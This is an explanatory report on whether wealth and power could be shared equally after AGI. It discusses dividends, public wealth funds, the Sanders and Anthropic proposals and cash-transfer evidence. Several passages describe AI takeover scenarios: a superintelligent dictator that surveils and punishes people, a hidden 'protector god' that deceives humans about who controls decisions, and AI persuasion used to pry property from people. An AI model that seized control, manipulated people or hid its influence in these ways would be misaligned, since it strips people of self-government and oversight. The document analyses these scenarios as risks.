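# Egalitarian futures after artificial general intelligence

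## What an egalitarian future after AGI would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all economically valuable mental work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. A world could in principle build AGI without going on to build superintelligence, and much of what follows depends on whether it would. This report is about whether people in a world with AGI could hold wealth and power widely and fairly equally, and what they would have to do to bring that about.

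Most people live from their work. Economists call the part of national income paid to workers the labour share. The rest goes to the owners of capital, meaning land, buildings, machines and companies. In a country with a labour share of 60 percent, workers receive 60 of every 100 dollars of income. If machines did that work instead, the 60 dollars would go to whoever owned the machines, unless a tax, fund or law sent it elsewhere. For AI, the machines are mostly compute, the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run their systems. Compute is expensive, and few organisations own much of it.

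In this report, an egalitarian outcome is a future in which people share political power as well as material benefits. This rules out a world where people live comfortably but have no say in how they are governed. It does not require identical incomes or a referendum on every decision.

### Who gains and who decides

People discussing how to share AI tend to conflate who receives the gains with who controls the systems. The gains are the income, goods, medicine and free time that AI produces. Control includes deciding what AI may do, who may use it and who can switch it off. Each can be widely shared or concentrated regardless of the other, which gives four combinations.

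| | Many people have a say over the systems | Few people have a say |
|---|---|---|
| **Most people receive the gains** | Voters set the rules for AI, and a public fund pays every citizen an equal dividend | An autocrat, or an AI, provides generously for everyone and answers to nobody |
| **Few people receive the gains** | An elected parliament regulates AI strictly but leaves the profits with a small group of owners | A company or a junta keeps both the machines and what they produce |

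The generous autocracy is the hard case because its subjects might live better than anyone alive today. Someone who cares only about living standards therefore has little reason to object to it, while someone who cares about how power is distributed has strong reason to.

The popular phrase "democratising AI" covers several different goals, which makes them easy to confuse. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four meanings that AI companies give it: wider use of AI, wider participation in building it, wider distribution of the profits, and a wider say in its governance. One company can mean several of these at once. Microsoft used the word for its plan to put AI into every application, while its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, used it for sharing the profits, and said that it would be a failure if most of the value went to a handful of companies on the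 American West Coast.

Profits concern who gains from AI, governance concerns who controls it, and use and development concern both. A pupil with an excellent AI tutor, for example, benefits from it but has no vote on what it may teach.

The four meanings can also conflict. Seger and colleagues point out that if the public wants tight limits on some kinds of system, honouring that wish makes governance more democratic but development less so. People can gain from a system without having access to it. Seger and colleagues' example is an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people apart from pharmaceutical researchers would benefit much from running it, and a malicious user could use it to find new toxins. A society could let a few designated users operate the tool and still give the medicines to anyone who needs them. This would share the gains but restrict use, and whether it shared control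 would depend on who chose the operators and who could dismiss them.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) focuses on who has a say in decisions. It uses a definition of democracy from the philosophers Christiano and Bajaj, which requires "a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage" of collective decision-making. By that standard, free downloads do not make AI democratic, because the people who download a model had no part in deciding what the developer trained it to do or whether to release it.

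The two questions affect each other unevenly, because whoever runs the systems can cut off a dividend, while people who live on the dividend cannot easily take over the systems. Rudolf and Florence recognise part of this difficulty in a mostly hopeful essay about a world of plenty, published on the Effective Altruism Forum. They write that automating mental work also automates decisions, and that handing decisions to machines is riskier than handing over manual labour because it hands over power. They also grant that politics and conflict could spoil a world that had the technology to end scarcity.

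### Four futures from *Life 3.0*

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) gave an early statement of the contrast by sketching twelve "aftermath" scenarios for a world that has raced towards AGI. They range from human extinction to a deliberate return to a pre-technological life like that of the Amish, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) describes each in a line or two. Tegmark offered them as possibilities to consider and did not claim to know which would happen. Four of them directly concern property, income and rule.

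The egalitarian utopia comes from Marshall Brain's 2003 novel *Manna*, which imagines a society where robots make everything and nobody owns anything. In Tegmark's account, people have abolished patents and copyrights, so anyone can use any design, and robots build whatever a person asks for from recyclable materials, using renewable energy. Land and energy are still limited, so to stop hoarders from taking too much, the government pays everyone a basic monthly income to spend on products and rent. The income covers any reasonable need, so people have almost no reason to try to earn more.

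In the novel, a founder sells one billion shares at $1,000 each, and each person can use only one. The founder spends the resulting trillion dollars on land in the Australian outback, mines and automated factories. Every resident then gets 1,000 credits a week. Housing mostly costs between 100 and 500 credits a week and an outfit costs 6, and many residents do not spend their full allowance. The narrator gets in because his father once bought two shares, but a billion shares are too few to include most of humanity.

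Brain is much less specific about power than about income. Newcomers must sign the founder's nine principles, which include "Nothing is anonymous" and "Obey the rules" but don't provide for a vote. The system logs everyone's walks and who looks up those records. Later the residents acquire Vertebrane, a network of brain implants whose computers can temporarily disable a person's movements when a crime seems imminent. Whoever sets the rules for that network holds great power over the other residents, even though everyone's income is equal. Tegmark describes the humans in this scenario as masters of their own destiny. They are in the sense that no machine rules them, but he does not explain how they choose their government.

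In Tegmark's libertarian utopia, many superintelligent AIs compete and collaborate, and they have agreed to no rules except the protection of private property, including human property. The AIs own most of the zones where the computing happens, and they are richer than humans by a larger factor than Bill Gates is richer than a homeless beggar. Humans get their income from land, the only thing they own that the machines want to buy. Most landowners sell a small piece in return for a guaranteed, permanent basic income for themselves and their descendants. Other groups live in human-only zones, where they have forbidden land sales to non-humans, and they too are better off than most people today. But nothing in the system helps people who start with no land, and Tegmark expects that some people could end up in squalor or indentured servitude. He also doubts that the arrangement would last, because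 the machines don't need humans and it is unclear why they would keep respecting human property. Even if they did, they could use superhuman persuasion to talk people into selling.

In the benevolent dictator scenario, a single superintelligence runs the world and enforces strict rules to make humans happy. Its machines supply everything, so everyone lives in luxury and leisure, and income hardly matters. People choose between sectors with their own local rules, including sectors for knowledge, hedonism and various religions, and at first they can move between them freely. A few rules apply everywhere, including bans on harming others, making weapons and building a rival superintelligence. Everyone wears a bracelet or an implant through which the AI can watch, sedate, punish or execute them. Most people approve of the system, though humans have no control over it. Those who want humans to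 have more freedom to shape their society keep quiet, because challenging the AI would be suicidal.

The protector god scenario is harder to classify. Here too one superintelligence has final authority, but it hides and intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling that they run their own lives. It might avert an accidental nuclear war through what looks like luck, or plant an idea for a useful invention in someone's sleep. Tegmark gives no special rules of property or income for this world, and people still make most of their own decisions. Their standard of living is lower than the AI could make it, because preserving their feeling of control means giving them only technology that humans could plausibly invent. The AI also lets some preventable suffering happen so as not to reveal itself. If polled, the inhabitants would probably say that they govern themselves, but they would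 be wrong about the decisions that matter most.

The egalitarian utopia is the only one of the four without a superintelligence, and Tegmark thinks its stability depends on that absence. *Manna* never explains why humans still do the inventing when their robots are so capable. He thinks trends within the story could end this stability. The implant network keeps improving and might become superintelligent. Many residents already live almost entirely in virtual reality, and developers are working on ways to keep their brains alive without their bodies. The natural next step would be to upload those minds into computers. Once a mind runs on hardware, little prevents it from being enlarged until it can redesign itself. The result would be far more capable than any human, and equal incomes would not preserve the old equality of power.

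Tegmark considers a remedy he calls the gatekeeper: a superintelligence whose only goal is to stop anyone from creating another one, with as little interference as possible. Humans could then keep their egalitarian society more or less indefinitely. But technological progress would stall for good, and the gatekeeper would not intervene if people inflicted great suffering on one another or even died out. It is also somewhat awkward to protect equality of power with a machine that nobody can overrule. People who want an egalitarian future therefore have to say either how the world would avoid building superintelligence or who would hold power over it.

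### One centre of power or many

Faster AI progress favours a single winner over many competing players. In the story that opens Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, a small team secretly builds an AI called Prometheus, makes a fortune by having it do paid piecework online, and becomes able to take over the world. Tegmark says the team had gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The team needed fast progress to gain this lead, because it left nobody time to copy the technology. If the same progress had taken decades, rivals would have caught up. Competition would also have removed the profits, because when several companies can offer the same automated piecework, its price falls to almost nothing and no one can double their money every day by selling it.

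A single winner might create a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. The term applies equally to a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, and a democratic world republic.

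So an egalitarian singleton is at least conceivable, and Bostrom sees an egalitarian argument for one. Without any world authority, one state or small group might gain a decisive lead and use it to appropriate enormous resources. A singleton that people had set up beforehand could have divided the benefits more fairly. His main worry is that a bad singleton would harm a whole civilisation. When a single country adopts a ruinous system today, some of its people can emigrate, better-run neighbours overtake it, and their example may inspire a revolt. A singleton would have no neighbours, and it might be permanent if surveillance and other security technology let it suppress every internal challenge. That would be a case of lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes practically impossible to change later. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form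 a singleton of some kind, partly because human societies have merged into ever larger units, though that trend is weak evidence about whether they will all merge into one.

### Who controls frontier AI in late 2026

Today there is neither a singleton nor anything like an equal distribution. A few companies in the United States and China build the frontier systems, the most capable at a given time. Their hardware comes from a few suppliers. Nvidia, Google and a handful of others design the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

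Ownership of the finished chips is concentrated too. According to *Hyperscalers control most compute*, a data analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The exact share is uncertain because the data do not capture every chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone held about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to some 5 million of Nvidia's H100 processors, a common unit of AI compute.

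OpenAI and Anthropic, however, mostly rent their compute from cloud companies, as Epoch AI notes, and much of Google's goes to outside customers or to internal uses other than its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The best guess in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of roughly 16 million in operation. Power over frontier AI therefore lies partly with the developers and partly with the companies that rent them compute. Governments have power over both, because they can tax companies, license them, or decide where chips may go, as the United States did in 2022 when it began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China. On these figures, a small group of firms could shape the rules for everyone else, but no single firm owns enough hardware for that alone to give it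 a decisive strategic advantage.

People who want AGI to serve everyone propose four broad approaches. Some would share the wealth, through dividends, public funds or citizen ownership, and worry less about who runs the AI systems. Others would share control of the systems, by giving many people access to powerful AI and the public a say in its rules. A third, more paternal approach is to let one authority, human or AI, manage things for everyone's benefit. A fourth, more diplomatic approach is for states to negotiate an international order. Supporters of these approaches disagree on five questions: whether equality still matters when everyone is rich, whether wealth would concentrate if human labour lost its value, whether citizens could keep political power once rulers no longer needed them, whether a world in which many people control powerful AI would be stable, and whether the benefits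 would reach countries that do not build AGI.

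## Sharing the wealth through dividends, public funds and citizen ownership

Wages spread income fairly widely because each person has only their own labor to sell. But people can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. The richest tenth of Americans own 93 percent of all shares, as Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. If AGI moves most income from wages to capital, a country that wants to keep income widely spread can tax the owners of capital and distribute the proceeds, or it can give everyone a share of the capital.

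*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) uses a simple model in which production needs physical capital, such as machines, robots and chips, and instructions for operating it, which can come from people or AI. While AI is a tool that somebody has to use, workers receive a substantial share of income. Once AI can do every essential task alone, instructions become plentiful and hardware becomes scarce, so the share of income going to hardware owners rises towards 100 percent. Growiec and colleagues conclude that only policies that target ownership of this hardware, or the income from it, would reduce inequality for long. A wage subsidy would top up labour income, whose share of the economy would be shrinking towards zero. The model assumes that AI stays aligned with human interests and leaves out most details of how markets work, so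 it shows the direction of change but not its timing or size.

Another argument for broad ownership is that it requires few other changes. Companies can keep competing, and nobody has to agree on who should train or run AI. The payments grow with the economy. Supporters also see widely held wealth as a way to spread power, because a person with a secure income can refuse a bad employer, move house, sue a company or pay for a political campaign. A socialist senator, a Republican president and the heads of several AI companies have all endorsed some version of broad ownership.

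Advocates of sharing the wealth mean quite different things by it. A monthly cheque and a voting share can be worth the same amount of money, but the share also gives its holder a say in how the company is run.

### Four instruments, ordered by control

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital, rather than over the income it produces. The table follows their order and adds compute grants, which fit roughly in the middle.

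| Instrument | Who pays in | Who votes the shares | What a citizen may sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Taxpayers, and after AGI mainly the owners of capital | The private owners | Nothing, and the state may ban borrowing against future payments |
| Public wealth fund | Companies, through a levy in cash or shares, or the state, from its own revenue | Managers whom the state appoints | Nothing, because the fund holds the assets |
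| Compute grant | The state or the AI companies, by setting computing time aside | The private owners | The computing time, if the rules allow resale |
| Universal basic capital | The state, which acquires shares and hands them out | Each citizen, or the manager of an index fund | The shares, at once or after a waiting period |

A basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone. Recipients influence companies only by electing the people who tax and regulate them. A legislature could repeal the payment, or let it fall behind by leaving it unchanged while prices or average incomes rise. Growiec and colleagues find that a basic income can reduce inequality as durably as shared ownership if taxes on capital pay for it and the amount rises with capital income. The two have similar effects on incomes in their model, but differ in who could take the money away and how easily. Trammell and Ho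 point out that rich countries have long supported the elderly and the disabled, whose labour employers do not value highly, so permanent transfers are at least possible. Whether such transfers would last once people's labour no longer gave them leverage depends more on political power than on finance.

A public wealth fund, which most governments call a sovereign wealth fund, is a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or the public budget. It makes the government a shareholder, able to vote at company meetings and receive dividends even if a company moves abroad, where the government might be unable to tax it. A regular payment of an equal amount from the fund to every adult is called a citizen's dividend. These funds can fail when politicians use them to rescue favoured companies or reward particular regions. A legislature can also keep the fund but cut the dividend,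 as has happened in Alaska. The state constitution protects the capital of the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue. But in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend needs an appropriation each year like any other spending.

A compute grant gives each citizen some computing time on AI hardware. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in 2024 that everyone might get a share of a future model's computing capacity to use, resell or donate to research, an idea he called "universal basic compute". This is more direct than cash because holders can use the machines for their own projects. But the grant carries no vote in the company that runs the data centre, and the company could change the terms of access. A grant fixed in hours would also lose value as chips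 improved, so it would have to be a share of total capacity. Most people have no project that needs much computing, so they would presumably sell their share, often to the large companies that already own the hardware. The grant would then become a basic income whose size depended on the price of compute.

Universal basic capital is a grant of income-earning assets to every citizen. Someone who owns shares outright can vote them and collect the dividends without going through the state. The United States already has a small scheme of this kind. Under a 2025 tax law, the Treasury puts $1,000 into an account for every American child born from 2025 through 2028, and the money stays in funds that track American share prices until the child grows up. But the fund managers usually vote the shares, so a country could make every citizen a shareholder and still leave control of its companies with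 a few investment firms.

People may also sell their shares early. In 1992 the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Inflation was high and few people could tell what the shares were worth, so many sold their vouchers for the equivalent of a few dollars, and company managers and investment funds bought them up. A ban on sales can prevent this. When the US Congress settled Alaska Native land claims in 1971, it set up corporations with Alaska Natives as shareholders and barred them from selling their shares. Most of those shares remain with the original holders or their families more than fifty years later. But a ban also means that a family that needs money for an emergency can't use its most valuable asset.

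Trammell and Ho offer three reasons for the state to give people capital rather than cash they could use to buy shares. People used to living on wages may save too little or invest badly. Widely held capital may protect everyone, including those who own none, by making it harder for a few rich people to dominate politics. And a single large fund may invest more cheaply than millions of small savers, and can invest in private companies that they cannot. Only the second reason concerns power, and a state-managed fund satisfies it least well because it moves shareholder votes from a few private owners to a few officials.

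Trammell and Ho take the ranking one step further with an option they admit sounds cartoonish, a device on some valuable equipment that would let each citizen owner direct the equipment or shut it down. They argue that a share certificate depends on a court to enforce it, whereas a switch would give its holder leverage closer to that of striking workers.

### The proposals of 2026

In April, OpenAI began the year's round of proposals with a paper that included a public wealth fund. The fund would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (quoted in Gardels). It would buy long-term assets in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. The Decoder points out that the paper leaves the fund's financing to policymakers and AI companies. The paper does suggest raising more tax from capital, and SiliconANGLE (2026) lists higher taxes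 on large capital gains, corporate income and sustained returns from AI among the options.

Gardels cites a more specific proposal that Altman made elsewhere, under which companies above a certain size should hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value each year. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years and half after about 28. That is slow if AGI arrives soon, but it would give investors decades to adjust.

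OpenAI calls the ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) "intentionally early and exploratory" on its summary page for the paper. By June 9 it had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers to finance. It has offered the fund for discussion, with no timetable.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to move much faster. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), introduced on June 18 as Senate bill 4825, would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI hardware, large AI models or advanced robotics. Each would pay a one-off levy in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million and give them to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. The company would pay no cash, but its existing shareholders' stakes would be halved. The rule would cover every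 class of share, so founders could not keep control through shares with extra votes. Whenever the company issued more shares later, to raise money or to pay staff, it would owe the fund an equal number. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares and appoint as many directors to each board as its holdings allowed. Sanders promises the government equal representation on each board in an opinion article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block decisions but would fall just short of the majority needed to pass them. In practice it would often win votes anyway, because the other half would belong to many owners who rarely vote together. The directors' goals would be worker welfare, public safety,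 fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and the bill would shield them from lawsuits if they pursued those goals at the expense of profit.

This is a serious attempt to share control as well as gains, but citizens would exercise that control indirectly, through commissioners chosen by elected politicians. The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from seven lists of names, four from the Senate majority leader and three from the speaker of the House. A party that controlled both chambers would therefore write all seven lists, although no more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for failings such as neglect of duty. They would have to publish their votes at least every quarter.

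Some critics object that a government can't be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, attributes this view to Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. The government also buys from these companies, taxes and investigates them, and may have to prosecute them. A second objection is that government ownership could reduce competition. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate rival companies, but American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* doubts that anyone could enforce this when the government's directors at every company have the same goals. Some people who worry about companies racing to build dangerous AI might welcome that coordination, but it is a real drawback for anyone who wants power to stay dispersed.

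Altman met Sanders in June. On NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, the senator said Altman had been "not enthusiastic" about the plan. Republicans held both chambers of Congress at the time. Democrats have since won both, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, but the form of any AI legislation is still unclear (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Sanders is still campaigning on the issue, and called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December (The New Republic). But his bill expires with the current Congress in January 2027, so he would have to introduce it again. Neither Democratic majority is large enough to override a presidential veto.

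President Donald Trump issued an executive order in February 2025 calling for a national fund to ease taxes on families and small businesses, but he has not tied the idea to AI. Leddy reported in June 2026 that his administration had since taken stakes in steel, chip and rare-earth companies, but that no formal fund existed. DeHaven argues that an executive order can't create a fund, so Congress would have to act.

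In *Investing in the public benefit*, published on October 18, 2026, Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If each rise builds on the last, a company worth ten times the baseline would have passed five such rises, and the fund could hold 15 percent. The money might go to charities or directly to particular groups, such as workers whose jobs AI has disrupted.

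Anthropic would own its "public benefit fund" entirely, and no citizen would have a right to a payment or a vote, so it is not a public wealth fund of the kind described above. It belongs with philanthropy in Trammell and Ho's ranking, below basic income, because it depends on the donor's continued goodwill. Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, replied that he would recommend giving the shares directly to the public, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The fund, the founders' pledge to donate 80 percent of their own equity, and a scheme that matches employees' donations would together direct about 20 percent of the company's shares to public purposes. Anthropic has not yet published the baseline or explained how it will govern the fund.

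### What a $7 trillion fund would pay

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates the fund's value from current share prices. Divided among 340 million Americans, $7 trillion is about $20,600 each. A cautious fund might pay out 4 percent of its value a year, or about $820 a person ($69 a month). The bill's rate of 5 percent gives about $1,030 a year, in line with the more than $1,000 that Sanders's office promises.

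That would help a poor family of four, but nobody could live on it. To pay every American $1,000 a month from a 4 percent payout, a fund would need about $102 trillion, almost fifteen times as much. Supporters reply that AI companies may grow enormously, and would have to for most people to lose their wages. This reply is somewhat persuasive, but it means that the dividend would start small and become a living income only if shareholders' profits grew as fast as workers' wages shrank.

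A 5 percent payout from a $7 trillion fund would require $350 billion in cash a year. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, so most of the money would have to come from company dividends, and many AI companies pay small dividends or none. Since a company pays the same dividend on every share of the same class, the companies would have to distribute about $700 billion for the fund to receive its half. They could do that only by investing less or earning far more. Congress would also have to appropriate the money every year, an arrangement that allowed Alaska's politicians to cut the state's dividend.

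The $7 trillion is uncertain. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, and they would probably fall if investors thought government directors would put other goals first. Technology shares can also collapse for other reasons. The Nasdaq, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell by 78 percent between 2000 and 2002. A similar fall would cut the $820 payment to about $180.

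Futurism objects that OpenAI's proposal would tie the public's wellbeing to the booms and busts of the technology industry. The objection is stronger against the Sanders fund, which would hold only AI companies, than against OpenAI's, which would also buy shares in other kinds of business. But there is a good argument that a fund of AI shares would work like insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares will fall, but people will still have their jobs. If AI replaces their jobs, the shares should rise, so the fund would pay most when people need it most. The insurance would fail if AI replaced workers but fierce competition kept AI companies' profits low, because the gains would go to customers, landowners and the firms that use AI. A fund that owned a bit of everything would protect against that.

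Norway's Government Pension Fund Global has invested the state's oil and gas revenue in foreign assets since 1996. By 2025 it was worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people, about seventeen times the Sanders figure. It owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, spread over thousands of companies. The government aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund a year, its expected return after inflation, so that the capital lasts indefinitely. This comes to over $10,000 per Norwegian, but the money goes into the national budget to pay for public services and is not paid out to individuals.

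Norway's fund is therefore a good financial model for an AI fund but a poor precedent for public control of AI. It may hold only a small minority of almost any company, and its managers aim for a good return at moderate risk. Sanders proposes public ownership of half of each company in a single industry, with directors who may put other aims ahead of returns. DeHaven also stresses that Norway had the advantage of already owning its oil. A government that wants half of an AI company has to take it from its current owners. Sanders answers that AI was trained on the writing, art and code of millions of people who received nothing for it, so the public has a claim to it much like its claim to oil under public land.

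How much citizens receive from a public fund depends at least as much on the rules for dividing its earnings as on its size. Alaska's fund holds more than $89 billion, according to a summary accompanying the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. That is about $120,000 per resident, nearly six times what the Sanders fund would hold per person. Yet the 2025 dividend was $1,000, less than 1 percent of each resident's share, because the legislature now spends most of the fund's yearly payout on the state government. The dividend also varies widely from year to year, falling from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023.

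### Evidence from Alaska and from a cash trial

Alaska has paid a dividend to adults and children every year since 1982, making it the longest-running test of universal cash in a rich country. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu examined whether the dividend led people to stop working. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had moved like Alaska's before 1982. After the dividend began, the share of Alaskans with a job was about the same as in the comparison group, while part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They argue that some people worked less because they had more money, while the extra spending in shops and restaurants created jobs for others.

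In *Universal Cash and Crime* (2020), Watson, Guettabi and Reimer used police reports from Anchorage, Alaska's largest city, to study what happens when the state pays its annual dividend. Incidents involving alcohol and drugs rose by 14 percent the day after the payment and stayed 10 percent higher over the next four weeks, while property crime fell by 8 percent. Part of this may come from paying the whole year's money at once, so monthly payments might have different effects.

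OpenResearch, a non-profit research group that Altman helped to fund, ran a randomised trial with much larger sums. It recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low household incomes in Texas and Illinois. For three years from late 2020, 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month with no conditions, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month as a comparison group. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), by Eva Vivalt and colleagues, found that the larger payment reduced the share of people in the labour market by 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Excluding the payments, the recipients' yearly income was about $1,500 lower than the comparison group's. The recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure.

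In the same trial, recipients spent roughly $300 more a month, especially on housing, food and transport. Stress fell and food became more secure in the first year, but those gains had faded by the second. Recipients built up more savings but also took on more debt, and three years of generous payments hardly changed their net worth. This gives some support to Trammell and Ho's first reason for handing out capital directly rather than cash, although the recipients had low incomes and urgent bills, and they knew that the payments would stop.

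These studies provide little evidence about a world without wages. Nearly everyone in them could still earn money, and almost all of them lived among people who did. A payment that tops up a wage leaves the recipient's job, routine and bargaining power in place. The most quoted result, a small drop in working hours, matters today because it reduces output and tax revenue, but it would hardly matter if machines did the work. A trial with 1,000 recipients also cannot show what happens to rents and prices when everybody gets the same increase, or how politics changes when most voters depend on one payment. Alaska's experience is informative about the politics, and it is fairly discouraging. Politicians cut the dividend when oil revenue fell, even though residents could vote, had jobs and liked the dividend.

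### Does sharing the proceeds leave the growth machine running?

Another objection is that the economic system itself is the problem. In *Less Is More* (2020), the anthropologist Jason Hickel argues that rich economies depend on constant growth, that this growth is wrecking the natural world, and that fairer distribution and good public services would let people live well without it. On that view, a dividend from AI profits shares the income but keeps the pressure to expand. It may even add to that pressure, because citizens whose payments rise with the profits of data centres have a reason to vote for more of them and to oppose limits on their use of land, water and power. Norway and Alaska fit this critique, since both built their funds by selling oil.

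Who owns an economy is a separate question from how fast it grows. If an economy stopped growing, somebody would still own its machines and collect the income from them. Equal ownership would arguably matter more then, because poor people could no longer hope to get richer through general growth. Ownership can also give the public a way to slow development. Sanders has said that Americans must be able to slow AI down, and his bill would let the government's directors choose environmental goals over profit.

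But his fund would base its payouts on the market value of the same companies, so directors who slowed them down would also cut everyone's dividend. Voters might accept that, or they might elect whoever promised a bigger dividend. A fund that held many kinds of asset would face a weaker version of this conflict, because the payment would not depend on a single industry. The government could weaken it further by spending the returns on schools, housing and health care, as Norway does with much of its money, so that household living standards depended less directly on last year's share prices. Citizens would then have less cash to spend as they chose, and it would matter more to them who ran the services.

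## Sharing control through wide access to AI and a public say in its rules

Suppose a public fund pays every adult $60,000 a year, and nearly everyone spends part of it on the same AI system, which teaches their children, manages their savings and summarises the news. The company that runs the system decides which questions it will answer, whose side it takes in a customer's dispute with a bank, and how it describes a proposal to tax AI companies. Most people have equal incomes, but a few people make decisions that shape everyone else's lives and that the others can't overrule.

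People who want to share control think a society is unequal if a few people control AI and everyone else receives a payment, however large. This is partly because whoever controls the AI could stop the payment. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how a developer could end up governing the world without staging a coup. Whoever builds superintelligence has to decide whose orders it follows, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If superintelligent labour then made up more than 99 percent of the economy, that board would decide what happened next, including whether to hand power to anyone else. Forethought says this depends on a rapid and sustained burst of software progress. With slower progress, rival companies, courts and parliaments would have more time to respond.

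Money also doesn't give people a say in many decisions. A rich family that dislikes the only good AI tutor can't buy a better one. People who live under a rule often notice its faults before the people who wrote it, but they need a vote or a rival supplier to get it changed.

Many people may not want this responsibility. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 58 percent of participants in the Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys, agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. But people can expect an AI to decide well without giving up the power to dismiss it, and only 28 percent agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

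### Barak's case against a good ruler

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, argues in *All Watched Over* (2026) against accepting even a kind and competent AI ruler. He is responding partly to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who suggested, with much uncertainty, that AI systems aligned with human values might one day decide how to distribute resources among people. Barak compares such an AI to a parent who rewards and punishes their children, and thinks it would be close to a benevolent dictator.

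Barak worries that concentrated power could be the "default path" for AI. He contrasts AI with personal computers. In the 1960s, computers were large machines from companies such as IBM, and many people on the left associated them with the military. Californian hobbyists in the 1970s hoped that computers would free people from big institutions, and small, cheap machines such as the Apple II made that hope realistic. AI is moving in the opposite direction, because developers make it more intelligent by adding compute, data and electricity. The few organisations that can afford this might capture all the value, and they might be tempted to hand more and more control to the AI itself.

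Barak expects AI to become far more intelligent than people, but he thinks that neither this nor the hardware AI runs on prevents legislators and institutions from choosing how to trade efficiency and safety against individual freedom. Some people say that AI is too dangerous for anyone except a government or a careful laboratory to control. Barak replies that governments have long used threats, including real ones, to take away people's freedoms. There were Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there, but he thinks the loss of liberty was not worth it in either case. Barak works on AI safety and wants safeguards, but he wants people to test how well the safeguards work rather than pursue perfect safety no matter what else is lost.

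Barak's main claim is therefore that nobody should be in charge, whereas people who believe that the good side has to win will want to hand control to the good company, the good government or the good AI. He thinks developers should train their models to behave well, but that a model's character can't replace a democratic process. He attributes the United States' 250-year survival to its checks and balances rather than to its presidents all being saints or geniuses. He concludes that developers have to build the distribution of power into AI from the start ("baked into the DNA"), because centralised means may not produce a decentralised future, just as bloody revolutions often lead to authoritarian regimes.

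The comparison with revolutions is a useful warning, but it doesn't prove much. After 1945 an American military occupation gave Japan a democratic constitution that has lasted. However, the occupiers answered to American voters and meant to leave. A company or an AI with a decisive lead might not answer to voters or intend to give up its power.

Readers also doubted that a decentralised world would last. One reader points out in a comment under *All Watched Over* that some goals reinforce themselves. Someone who wants money and power can reinvest what they gain, unlike someone who wants good relationships, and many independent actors would struggle to agree on restraining the first person. Another comment describes a world that spends 99 percent of its resources on growth and gives 1 percent to humans, who have no say in where the economy expands. Someone replies in the same discussion that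 people can choose how much autonomy to give AI agents. They can if they act together, but a company that keeps slow humans in charge may lose business to one that doesn't.

### What open weights, compute and personal agents give people

Barak does not explain in detail how developers could build distribution into AI. Several measures might help, each giving ordinary people a different kind of power.

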